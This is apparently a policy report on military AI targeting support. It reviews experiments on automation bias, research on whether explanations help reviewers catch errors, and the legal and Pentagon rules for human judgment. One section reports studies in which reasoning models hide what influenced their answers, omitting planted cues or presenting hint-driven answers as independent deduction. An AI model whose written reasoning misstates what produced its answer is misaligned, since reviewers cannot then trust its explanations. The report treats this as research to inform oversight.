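| Did not change their answer when the AI advice was right | 44.4% | 45.1% | All easier rounds with AI advice |
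| Changed their answer after any advice | 14% | 23% | All rounds with advice from a human or AI |

The top two rows both show how often people followed wrong AI advice, but with different denominators. Cadets did so 20 times in 516 rounds (3.9 per cent). The advice was wrong in only about half of those rounds, so counting only the rounds with wrong advice roughly doubles both rates. The statistical model also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and people's views and knowledge of AI. The higher figures are more useful to a commander who wants to know how often a wrong recommendation will change a reviewer's mind.

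Even these figures understate how many wrong recommendations would get through, because a cadet who had already made the same mistake as the software, and kept to it, isn't counted as showing automation bias. Cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly during practice. If they did equally well in the main rounds, about 8 out of 100 wrong recommendations would change a correct answer, and about 23 more would get through because the cadet had already made the same mistake.

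The third row is the paper's measure of algorithm aversion, but most of the cases it counts are probably not aversion. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice. The paper counts 516, so it seems to have included all of them, even those in which the advice agreed with the cadet. If the advice was right in half of them, the 229 cases of "aversion" would be nearly 90 per cent of the rounds with correct advice. In most of those cases, the cadet had probably already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

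So the study doesn't show that cadets rejected correct advice 44 per cent of the time, and it can't support the paper's conclusion that people are much more likely to dismiss correct advice than to accept wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues partly acknowledge this problem, noting that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the algorithm.

The rates in the last row come from the paper's summary tables. The paper's text gives lower rates, 6.5 per cent for cadets and 11.6 per cent for the public, and doesn't explain the difference. The tables are probably more reliable, because their figure for the public matches the 23 per cent in the original study.

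The paper breaks the rates down by type of adviser only in its text, and the ratio between those rates matters more than their level. Cadets changed their answer almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training (8.5 against 4.6 per cent), and it made almost no difference whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm. The young members of the public barely distinguished between tested and untested advisers. The "well-tested" advice was no more accurate, so the cadets were responding to a description, even though their behaviour looks like calibrated trust. In a headquarters, such a description might come from the manufacturer.

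### Was it their training?

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI. Kahn and colleagues suggest that this helped, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets were both enthusiastic and cautious about AI. They were more likely than the public to find it exciting, but on balance they disagreed that it is more accurate than humans, whereas the public agreed.

A simpler explanation is that cadets were better at recognising aircraft. The young members of the public got 52 per cent right in practice, which is hardly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has no reason to reject advice, but a cadet who has matched the wings and tail to the guide does. The gap remained after the model adjusted for practice scores, which counts against this explanation, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The same model showed no significant effect of AI background, which weakens the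 view that knowledge of AI made the difference.

The comparison has other limits. No lives depended on the answers in either group. The cadets were students taking a 12-minute survey for a tiny amount of course credit, and fewer than half of those invited took part. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when chatbots had become common.

Automation bias also includes missing a problem because the software raises no alert. The study couldn't measure this because participants always received advice before they could revise an answer.

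### Would people kill on a robot's advice?

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much greater deference. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants, who had been reminded that mistakes could kill children, could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

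The first experiment had 135 participants, who met the robot in person or on a screen. When it disagreed with them, they changed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of rounds, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent when the robot disagreed. In an online version with 423 people, participants changed their answers in 67.3 per cent of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65.0 per cent to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than chance. A robot that looked and behaved more like a person had only slightly more influence than a plain machine with a text box.

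Participants showed some reluctance to kill. They were less likely to defer to the system if they had first identified the people in the image as civilians.

Whether participants trusted the robot too much depends on what they could have known. If a person's mistakes are unrelated to an adviser's, someone who is right 72 per cent of the time should give way only to an adviser who is right more often. The robot was right half the time, so following it was a mistake. But participants never learned whether an answer had been correct, and those in the online version rated the robot as more capable than themselves.

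Holbrook and colleagues suggest that the frequent disagreement could have made participants suspicious. But it would have been weak evidence that the robot was unreliable, because a robot that was right 90 per cent of the time would have disagreed with a typical participant in about four of the 12 rounds, and the random robot disagreed in about six.

The experiments had no human adviser for comparison, so some of the effect may be ordinary deference to a second opinion. Holbrook and colleagues also stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they want it repeated with soldiers and police officers. The experiments do show how readily unsure people follow a system they know nothing about. People deferred to the system more often than in the aircraft study, probably because they could no longer see the image and had to rely on memory.

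### What do tests on military personnel show?

In an Australian experiment with trainee officers, AI labels had no detectable influence on whether they shot. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*) asked 54 trainees to act as gunners protecting a patrol. The trainees watched short films in which a person appeared with a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera, and decided whether to shoot. Some films had a correct label like those image-recognition software produces, some had a wrong one and some had none.

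The labels made no significant difference. The researchers suspected that the films were too clear, so they darkened and blurred them for a second group of 27. Correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 per cent, but the labels still had no significant effect. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that such labels matter little in simple situations where people are confident in what they see.

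The second test had so few participants, though, that it could easily have missed a real effect. For one set of blurred films, when the person wore a uniform and held a rifle, the researchers' model predicted that 87 per cent of decisions would be correct with wrong labels and 70 per cent with no labels. Wrong labels would not be expected to improve decisions, so a gap this large shows how imprecise the estimates were.

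The trainees' own visual judgement was not very reliable either. In the clear version of the same films, the modelled chance of a correct decision was 94 per cent when the uniformed person held a rifle, but only 32 per cent when the person held a camera. Most trainees would therefore have shot someone carrying a camera, perhaps because the camera had an unusual shape. Trusting correct labels more could have prevented some of these mistakes.

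The largest military study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution. They built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

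This study is the best evidence against the claim that soldiers simply defer to AI, because it was large and used military personnel and a realistic interface. But comparing responses to officers and software can't show whether people approve too many strikes from both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that participants approve 70 per cent of strikes proposed by officers and 60 per cent of those proposed by software, when the evidence justifies only 50 per cent of each. They would trust software less than they trust officers, but still too much. Shereshevsky also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

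The result is hard to reconcile with the 20-second checks that an Israeli officer described in Gaza. The army's rules may explain those checks, but so may the division of work, because the army assessed identity and civilian harm at different stages. Participants in the experiment were most cautious when they could see that many civilians might die, but someone who only confirms a target's identity doesn't have the number of likely deaths in mind. Dividing the work may therefore make people less careful, though nobody seems to have tested this.

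### Do people trust AI too much?

These results don't support a general rule that people trust AI too much or too little. Cadets gave way to advice in at most 28 per cent of disagreements, the Australian trainees took little notice of labels, and the Israeli personnel preferred human sources, but Holbrook's participants often followed a robot whose advice was random.

People seem to be influenced more by whether they can check an AI's answer than by their general attitude to AI. They tend to keep their own answer when they can see the evidence and know what to look for, and to accept the AI's when they are unsure. This is a concern for nominations of suspected militants, which reviewers can't check by eye as they can a tank. Much of the reassuring evidence comes from tasks that people can check by eye, so it may not apply to these nominations.

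In all the aircraft and robot experiments, people also gave their own answer before seeing the advice. An analyst using Maven may see the yellow box before forming any opinion, which probably makes independent judgment harder.

Operators are also likely to trust a good system more as they gain experience with it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 300 are wrong. Wary reviewers catch 60 per cent of the mistakes, so 120 get through. The software then improves until only 50 are wrong. The reviewers, who now rarely see a mistake, catch 10 per cent, so 45 get through.

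The extra trust seems to have done no harm so far, since fewer mistakes get through than before, but it could if the war moves to terrain that the software handles badly. If 300 nominations are wrong again, reviewers who still catch only 10 per cent will let 270 through. These numbers are invented, and an experiment of ten or twelve rounds can't show how far trust would drift in practice, let alone what months of such work do to a reviewer.

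Operators may also keep repeating a system's errors after they stop using it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports three non-military experiments in which people relied too much on a biased AI. In the third, people kept making the AI's errors after its help ended. If analysts learn in the same way, taking the software away for a day wouldn't make their judgments independent of it.

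These experiments don't measure two other problems. The first is that software can narrow the options before a commander sees them, which War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes from automation bias. Even a commander who trusts the software's list exactly as much as it deserves can't question what was left off it. The second, described in an article from the Australian Army Research Centre, is that soldiers may take less care if they can blame the software for a mistake. Experiments don't capture this because the volunteers have little to be blamed for.

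### Can training produce the right amount of trust?

The evidence that training helps is encouraging but indirect. Cadets made fewer automation-bias errors than the public, and in the nine-country study people who knew more about AI seemed to judge better when to change their minds. But no experiment covered here randomly assigned people to training, so the better results may reflect differences that existed before it.

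Such an experiment would be easy to run at a military academy. Half the cadets could practise with software and see its mistakes, including those made with high confidence, while the other half attended a lecture on automation bias. Both groups would then review new cases, some with wrong advice and some with right advice that contradicted their first answer. Researchers would need to report the results for wrong and right advice separately, because a course that merely made cadets suspicious would lead them to follow fewer wrong recommendations but also to reject more right ones, as the crew of the Vincennes reportedly did.

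Good training can't make up for a procedure that directs staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the organisation rather than to operator bias.

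## Do explanations help people catch errors?

People rely on software most when they can't check its answer themselves. In experiments, showing people how the software reached its answer has done surprisingly little to help them catch errors. Explanations often make people more willing to accept an answer without making them better at noticing a wrong one. Most of this evidence comes from medicine and other civilian work, so it applies to targeting only to the extent that the tasks are similar.

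### What can an explanation show?

The most familiar kind of explanation shows which inputs drove the output. Software can estimate this by changing or hiding parts of the input and measuring how much the output changes. For an image, the result is usually a heat map that colours the most influential areas. The main limitation, according to *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), is that these explanations show which parts of the input the model uses, but not how it uses the information in them.

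Software can also search its stored examples and show the ones most similar to a new case. An officer might see five buildings previously labelled as drone workshops. But the software may have matched them on something trivial, such as roof shape, and the labels may be wrong.

An explanation can show how uncertain the system is, either as a confidence score or as a list of its two most likely answers. This is useful only if the scores are reliable in the conditions where the system is being used. The Air Force program's scores were not, since its confidence was 90 per cent but it was right about a quarter of the time.

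A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the software's output. For example, it might report that the building would have scored below the threshold without the crates in the yard, so the officer knows to look at the crates. But other changes might have had the same effect, and an officer who sees only one may think the whole case depends on it.

Provenance describes the data rather than the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes an auditable chain from the source data through the recommendation and decision to the action and its effects. To produce one, software has to keep each record's dates, sources and edits attached to it at every step. Provenance can mislead if readers misunderstand what a date means. If someone corrected a spelling mistake in a building's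 record yesterday, the record may look current even though nobody has checked the building for years.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of civilian classification tasks ("XAI" stands for explainable AI). People who received AI advice with an explanation did better than people without any help by 0.52 standard deviations (about 4,600 participants), but that difference includes the benefit of the advice itself. Explanations improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations over the same kind of advice alone (about 7,700 participants). If participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that would be a gain of less than one point.

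Even this small gain may be an overestimate. In the studies with a low risk of bias, the effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant, while in those with a high risk it was 0.28. The effect did not differ significantly between explanations that showed influential inputs, similar cases or counterfactuals.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined whether people and AI together beat whichever of the two is better alone. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), their analysis of 74 studies found that on average the combinations did worse, and that neither explanations nor confidence scores led to a combination that beat both. Beating both is a demanding standard for an army, which can't always know in advance whether its analysts or its software will do better.

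These averages also combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, and only the latter show whether explanations help people catch errors. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments, including 11 in healthcare and five in national security, with 19,774 participants in total. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users, but are often not enough to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Very simple explanations left people more vulnerable to wrong advice, complex ones added to their mental load, and offering several kinds of explanation didn't solve the problem.

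In one of the medical experiments in their review, radiologists were shown heat maps over mammograms. The maps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they tended to lead to over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the coloured areas and neglected the rest. The overall differences between the groups were not significant, so this result is only suggestive.

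A larger medical trial gives clearer evidence that explanations may not help people catch errors. Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues tested how well hospital clinicians diagnosed pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They randomly gave 226 clinicians AI predictions with explanations and 231 the predictions alone, according to The Hospitalist. Without explanations, predictions from a systematically biased AI lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. With explanations, accuracy still fell by about nine points, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Some explanations exposed the fault by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that even these didn't help clinicians recover the lost accuracy.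 The clinicians may not have understood what the highlighting meant, or may have assumed that the AI had found something they didn't know.

Müller's review of 68 studies of heat maps suggests that the maps' value depends on the task. When people had to judge the AI, for example by predicting whether it would be right, any benefit usually came on images the AI got wrong, but when they had to judge the image itself, it usually came on images the AI got right. An officer who reviews a nomination is judging the image, so the maps are least likely to help when the AI has made a mistake.

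The pattern is similar when people see the model's two most likely answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), this raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on 46 questions the AI had answered correctly. On 76 questions it had got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. The paper interprets this as over-reliance, although participants did no worse on those questions than without help. When people instead answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers, there was no such imbalance, but accuracy on the questions the AI had got right was 25.1 points lower than with the two answers.

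*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues) offers a possible reason why the average effect is so small. In the experiment, 200 people classified prices with an AI's help. Explanations directly made them less likely to follow bad advice, but also increased their trust in the system, which made them more likely to follow it. If these two effects are about equally strong, explanations will seem to make no difference to how often people follow bad advice.

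Explaining why a system fails can make people rely on it more. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) describes a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people relied more on a simulated decision aid after learning why it made mistakes. Greater reliance helps if the aid is more accurate than its users, but the researchers also tested an aid that made twice as many mistakes as the participants.

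Explanations in ordinary prose have not done much better. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), neither written nor visual explanations significantly improved people's ability to follow right advice and ignore wrong advice. *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that analyses written by a language model did not significantly change people's accuracy or reliance on the AI when they predicted incomes and whether offenders would reoffend. Prose may even be too persuasive. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that when evaluators screened real entries to a social-impact competition, a language model's written reasons made them more likely to follow its recommendations, especially recommendations to reject.

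The best military evidence is the experiment on Israeli personnel reported in *Black Box Warfare*. Explanations made participants less averse to the software and led them to evaluate its recommendations more thoughtfully, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security. Participants who are less averse probably approve more targets, which is an improvement only if the additional targets are valid.

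Suppose software makes 1,000 nominations, 900 right and 100 wrong. Without explanations, reviewers approve 70 per cent of the right ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. With explanations, those rates rise to 85 and 50 per cent.

| | Right nominations approved | Wrong nominations approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 630 | 40 | 690 |
| With explanations | 765 | 50 | 815 |

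In this invented case, accuracy rises from 69 to 81.5 per cent, but the army also attacks ten more wrong targets. The explanations would look like a success in a study that reported only accuracy.

Making people think before they see the advice seems to work better than explaining the advice. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues that made participants answer first, wait for the AI's recommendation or ask for it. These measures reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than explanations did, but participants liked them less because they took more effort. Most research may also overstate how much explanations help. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) classifies 20 studies as using several steps, typically with people answering before they see the advice, and only four as showing the advice from the start, as happens when officers see the software's label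 as soon as an image opens.

### Do a language model's written reasons explain its answer?

A language model can give reasons for any answer, but it generates them the same way as the rest of its text, which doesn't guarantee that they match what produced the answer. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it matches what produced the answer. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and their reasoning is more faithful than that of older models because those steps can influence the answer. But the model may still leave out other things that influenced it.

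To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers often plant a cue in the question, such as a hint that the user favours a certain answer. If the cue changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a non-reasoning DeepSeek model. Even with R1, a reader wouldn't learn what had changed the answer in about four in ten cases.

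*Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which Cornish and Rogers gave the same model 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A model that uses a hint to reach the right answer, but presents a series of deductions instead, will look better at reasoning than it is. *Lie to Me* also describes a test in which researchers shorten a model's written reasoning, paraphrase it or insert mistakes. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend much on those steps.

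*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on standard test questions with no planted hints. One sign is that a model argues for the same answer to two contradictory questions. An officer could check for this by asking whether a building is more likely to be a drone workshop than a furniture workshop, then asking the reverse in a new conversation. If the model answers yes both times, neither explanation deserves much weight.

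Users may also see only part of the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how the thinking text of reasoning models differs from their final answers, and usually only the final answer goes into a report.

These tests used general questions and puzzles, and DeepSeek-R1 is now almost two years old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to the models inside Maven. The risk is still relevant to staff work, because an officer's request often contains a cue. If the officer writes that the unit believes a building is a drone workshop, that belief may sway the model without appearing in its written reasons, which might mention only the crates in the yard. A link to each source document is more useful than a fluent argument, because an officer can check the document even if the model's explanation doesn't reflect how it reached its answer. The officer would still have to look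 for documents that the model left out.

### One nomination on three displays

Suppose software wrongly nominates the former furniture workshop as a drone workshop, with a score of 92 per cent. The image model may have misclassified crates of table legs as crates of wings, or the database may still list a drone unit that left two years ago.

The first display shows only the score, so the officer sees the same 92 per cent in both cases. Even if the score is reliable, the officer can't tell whether this nomination is one of the 8 in 100 that are wrong. The score can help the officer spot a weak nomination, such as one at 55 per cent, but not a wrong one with a high score. A note that the software was well tested might also sway the officer, as it did the cadets studied by Kahn and colleagues.

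The second display adds a heat map over the satellite image. If the map highlights a patch of snow on the roof, the officer can see that the model relied on something irrelevant, and reject the nomination. If it highlights the crates, the officer knows where to look, but still can't tell what is inside them. The colour may also draw attention away from a furniture van at the gate. A heat map explains only what the software detected, so it won't mark a school next door that the software failed to recognise. Romeo and Conti cite a study by Matzen and colleagues in which people found it harder to notice targets an AI had missed than to notice its false alarms.

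The third display is a card with the history of the record:

> Record created: three years ago
> Last direct report of drone activity: 26 months ago
> Last human check: 19 months ago, using the original image
> Conflict: the military database lists a drone unit, but a business directory updated last month lists a furniture maker

The officer now has a reason to doubt the nomination and can request a new image and find out who runs the business. The card wouldn't show that the model had misread the crates, but the conflicting information might lead the officer to look at them again.

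| Display | Misread image | Outdated record | Conflicting sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 92% | No | No | No |
| Heat map | Sometimes, if it highlights something irrelevant | No | No |
| Record card | Only indirectly | Yes, if the dates are right | Yes, if the software can search both sources |

Even a perfect explanation of the model would not correct an outdated database entry. It might accurately show that the building scored highly because the database lists a drone unit there, even though the unit is gone. The explanation would help only if it led the officer to question the entry, and somebody would then have to correct the entry so that the same building didn't come up again the next week.

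The strike on the Minab school also shows the limits of a card. A card that drew only on the official database would have shown an old record but no conflicting information, because the analyst's note about the building was stored elsewhere. Commanders reportedly bypassed alerts about old intelligence, so displaying a record's date helps only if someone has the time and authority to stop the nomination.

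There seems to be no controlled experiment on cards like this in targeting. The nearest evidence in Romeo and Conti's review comes from hiring software. In a study by Kupfer and colleagues, people who checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Telling them that the AI could be wrong made them check more, but stressing their responsibility did not. Highly condensed displays reduced checking but did not make decisions worse. Showing an officer a specific conflict between two sources may therefore prompt more checking than reminding the officer that they are accountable.

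### Explainability or tested reliability?

Many people argue that AI should have to be explainable when lives depend on it. A test result is an average over many cases, but a commander has to decide about one building. An explanation may also reveal that a model relies on a misleading cue, such as the colour of the ground, before it is used on terrain where that cue fails. And people who have to answer for a strike can't explain it well if all they know is that the score was high. Regulators have similarly suggested that explanations could limit the harm from biased medical AI, but Jabbour said that nobody had established whether they do.

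The opposing view is that evidence of reliability matters more than explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it worked. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) recommends clearly defining what a military system is for, testing it under different operational conditions, and telling users where it performs well and badly. It gives the example of a model that learns to find flooded buildings in aerial images of Houston and may not work in Germany, where the landscape is very different. On this view, explanations are most useful to the engineers who build and repair the systems. Müller's review gives this some support, since heat maps helped with wrong predictions mainly when people were studying the AI itself.

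For operators, the experiments favour the second view. Clinicians couldn't use the explanations they were given to spot an obviously biased model, so those explanations were a poor substitute for finding the bias before anyone relied on the model. But the argument for reliability depends on somebody testing the models. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few tactical or operational models, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. No independent test of Maven is public.

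Tests are also less reliable for judging who is a combatant or what a workshop is used for, because the test labels may contain the same mistakes as the software's records. For those nominations, an officer needs to see the underlying evidence, including its age and anything that contradicts it. This is less demanding than explaining the model, and often more useful. Müller cites a review by Fok and Weld which suggests that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Probasco and colleagues want commanders to ask how the data was collected and how often it is updated. A supplier can answer those questions even if nobody can explain why the model produced a score of 92 per cent.

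## What do law and military policy require of the human decision-maker?

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, places its duties on people. An officer who approves an attack must take the same care whether a scout, an informant or a program nominated the target. Military policies add more detailed rules, but many of them apply to weapons and may not cover software that only recommends targets.

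### The duties behind an approval

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran haven't ratified it, but its central rules on attacks are also largely customary law, which binds every state.

The basic rule is distinction. Forces may attack combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives, but not other civilians or their property. A furniture workshop becomes a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it would bring a definite military advantage. If there is doubt about whether a normally civilian building, such as a house or a school, is being used for military action, the attacker must presume that it isn't. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions doesn't specify how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified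 the protocol, it declared that it understood the matching rule for people to apply only when the doubt is substantial.

Article 57 of the protocol requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, so the duty applies to the staff who prepare the attack as well as to the commander.

A confidence score can contribute to verification but can't replace it. Suppose a building is scored at 92 per cent as a target and the score is reliable. An officer who approves the attack on the score alone, without opening a report in the file which shows that the carpenters have moved back in, has not done everything feasible to verify the target. Another officer might lawfully attack a building with a lower score after checking every available source and resolving the doubt. Blanchard and Bruun treat it as an open question how far people may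 rely on probabilistic advice for such judgments.

Human Rights Watch argues that attackers must be able to anticipate how a system will behave, so using a poorly tested one against people or objects is unlawful even if no civilian is harmed. This argument is convincing for a weapon that fires on its own but less so for software that makes recommendations, because armies have long used unreliable informants and can do so lawfully if they check what the informants tell them. Using unreliable software can be defended in the same way only if the check is independent of the software and its data.

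Proportionality is a separate duty. Commanders must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Doubt about the target also reduces the advantage they can expect. Suppose staff expect an attack on the workshop to kill two neighbours. If there is only a 60 per cent chance that the workshop makes drones, the expected advantage is 40 per cent smaller than if they were certain, but the neighbours face the same danger. The law doesn't prescribe this calculation, but a commander who sees only the words "drone workshop" will probably overestimate the advantage.

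Forces must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Meeting this duty depends on new information reaching somebody who can stop the attack.

The legality of an attack that kills civilians by mistake depends on whether the attackers took feasible precautions, given the information reasonably available to them at the time. States agree that responsibility stays with humans, but Blanchard and Bruun warn that it may be hard to assign. In the workshop's case, an engineer chose the training data, one commander set the threshold, an analyst confirmed the label and another commander approved the strike, so each of them could blame the others.

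### What is "feasible" when software makes a check cheap?

A protocol on mines and booby traps, which Human Rights Watch cites, defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Staff in a headquarters may therefore be required to make a check that would be impossible for a patrol under fire.

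Shoker and Dorsey argue that technology can raise the standard by which the law judges an attack when it makes additional precautions feasible. For example, searching public maps and business directories by hand for 1,000 targets could take one analyst about four weeks. If software did the search and flagged 50 conflicts, the analyst could examine them at ten minutes each in a little over eight hours. An army that had months to prepare its list would find it very hard to argue that an eight-hour review was impracticable.

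Armies with better tools therefore have heavier duties, which could discourage them from buying the tools. But what is "feasible" already depends on a force's equipment, since a drone overhead lets it look before it fires. The argument is weaker for a tool that an army could have bought but didn't, because the duty to verify concerns what people can do with the means they have. It is much less clear that the duty obliges a government to buy new tools.

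Human Rights Watch argues that armies can't use time pressure as an excuse for skipping even a simple check if they created that pressure themselves by choosing a fast, AI-assisted way of fighting. This isn't explicit in Article 57, so it is an interpretation. It is persuasive for planned attacks, because commanders who choose both the date of an attack and the length of the target list can postpone the targets they haven't checked. It is less persuasive for a missile launcher that may fire within minutes, where waiting could also get people killed. The definition of "feasible" includes military considerations, so speed is sometimes a legitimate reason to skip a check.

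It is also unclear what information counts as available. The analyst's note about the Minab school was reportedly stored outside the target database. A commander who could not see it may not be personally at fault, but the state that kept its records this way has a weaker excuse.

### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is the current version of Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023). It requires the department to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

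The directive doesn't define "appropriate". American diplomats have defended the flexible wording at the United Nations, arguing that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation. This is reasonable, since a ship's crew has less time to stop an incoming missile than a headquarters has to decide whether to strike a building. But outsiders can't tell from the wording when the level is too low. The requirement also covers only the weapon's design, which must allow operators to exercise judgment. It doesn't govern how much judgment they then exercise, although the directive separately requires them to take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

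Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for urgent defence. The group doesn't propose this minimum for decision support, where it would be far too short. The 20-second checks in Gaza that an Israeli officer described would easily meet it.

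The 2023 revision expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24, according to Breaking Defense. It added ethical principles, a flowchart of the decisions a weapon programme has to pass and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) credits the directive's review procedures with ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within a set area, resist enemy manipulation and allow people to stop them.

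Gallego wrote a week after the presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive. The memorandum's stated aims include eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and Gallego feared that a rushed revision would weaken testing and human judgment. The 90-day deadline for the update passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version by early December. Any new text may also change quickly because, according to CSIS, the memorandum orders a review every year.

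### Why rules for weapons may miss software that recommends

The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon has barely changed since the first version in 2012, which the Federation of American Scientists reported on at the time. Maven does not meet that definition because people select the targets, and Maven only gives them recommendations and passes on their orders. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls Maven "a non-lethal application with lethal implications".

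The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons. Its definition of these weapons mentions software that points out potential targets to operators and helps rank them, but it treats these tasks as functions of a weapon. A program that ranks targets on a missile launcher's own display would therefore fall under the directive, while the same program in a headquarters platform probably wouldn't.

The headquarters must still follow American targeting procedures, including legal review and the no-strike list, for a target from any source. The directive doesn't set requirements for the software itself, such as testing before use and approval by senior officials.

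Gallego asked Hegseth how the revised directive would prevent attacks on American troops caused by the recommendations of decision-support systems. CSIS proposes that software connecting the steps from finding a target to striking it should count as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring platforms like Maven under rules for weapons, but the effect would depend on how strict those rules were. Just Security recommends a more modest change, which is to tighten the directive's definitions because people often confuse its categories.

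International law has a similar gap. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful. Autonomous weapons clearly need such a review, but Blanchard and Bruun find it less clear whether decision-support systems do, especially when the software is only one component of a larger system. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role in the law of war, argues that states should review software built into weapon platforms and software that influences how forces use weapons. This would include software that nominates targets, which is sensible given the consequences of nominating one. Read literally, it might also include weather-forecasting software, so states would need to decide how direct the influence has to be.

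The US-launched 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers decision support as well as weapons. Countries that endorse it undertake to train against automation bias, give their systems clearly defined uses, test them throughout their service life and have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications. But the declaration isn't legally binding, and nobody checks whether countries comply. Human Rights Watch objects that the abstract language about "responsibility" in such initiatives may obscure the duties states already have. The declaration covers far more software than Directive 3000.09 but gives much less detail about what officials must do.

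Israel requires an analyst to check AI recommendations independently, a rule more specific than most national policies, though soldiers' testimony casts doubt on how well units followed it. Britain's position is less settled. Its prototype targeting system, ASGARD, reportedly keeps a human in the loop, but Human Rights Watch cites a report that officials haven't ruled out more autonomy later.

### The UN talks

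States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so any country can block an agreement.

Before a conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil and six other countries proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding.

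Reports differ on how much the UN conference achieved. In The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), the conference's chair, Julien Thöni, says states agreed to start drafting an international instrument. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) emphasises the lack of a firm commitment. Both are fair, because two years of drafting may still end without an agreement.

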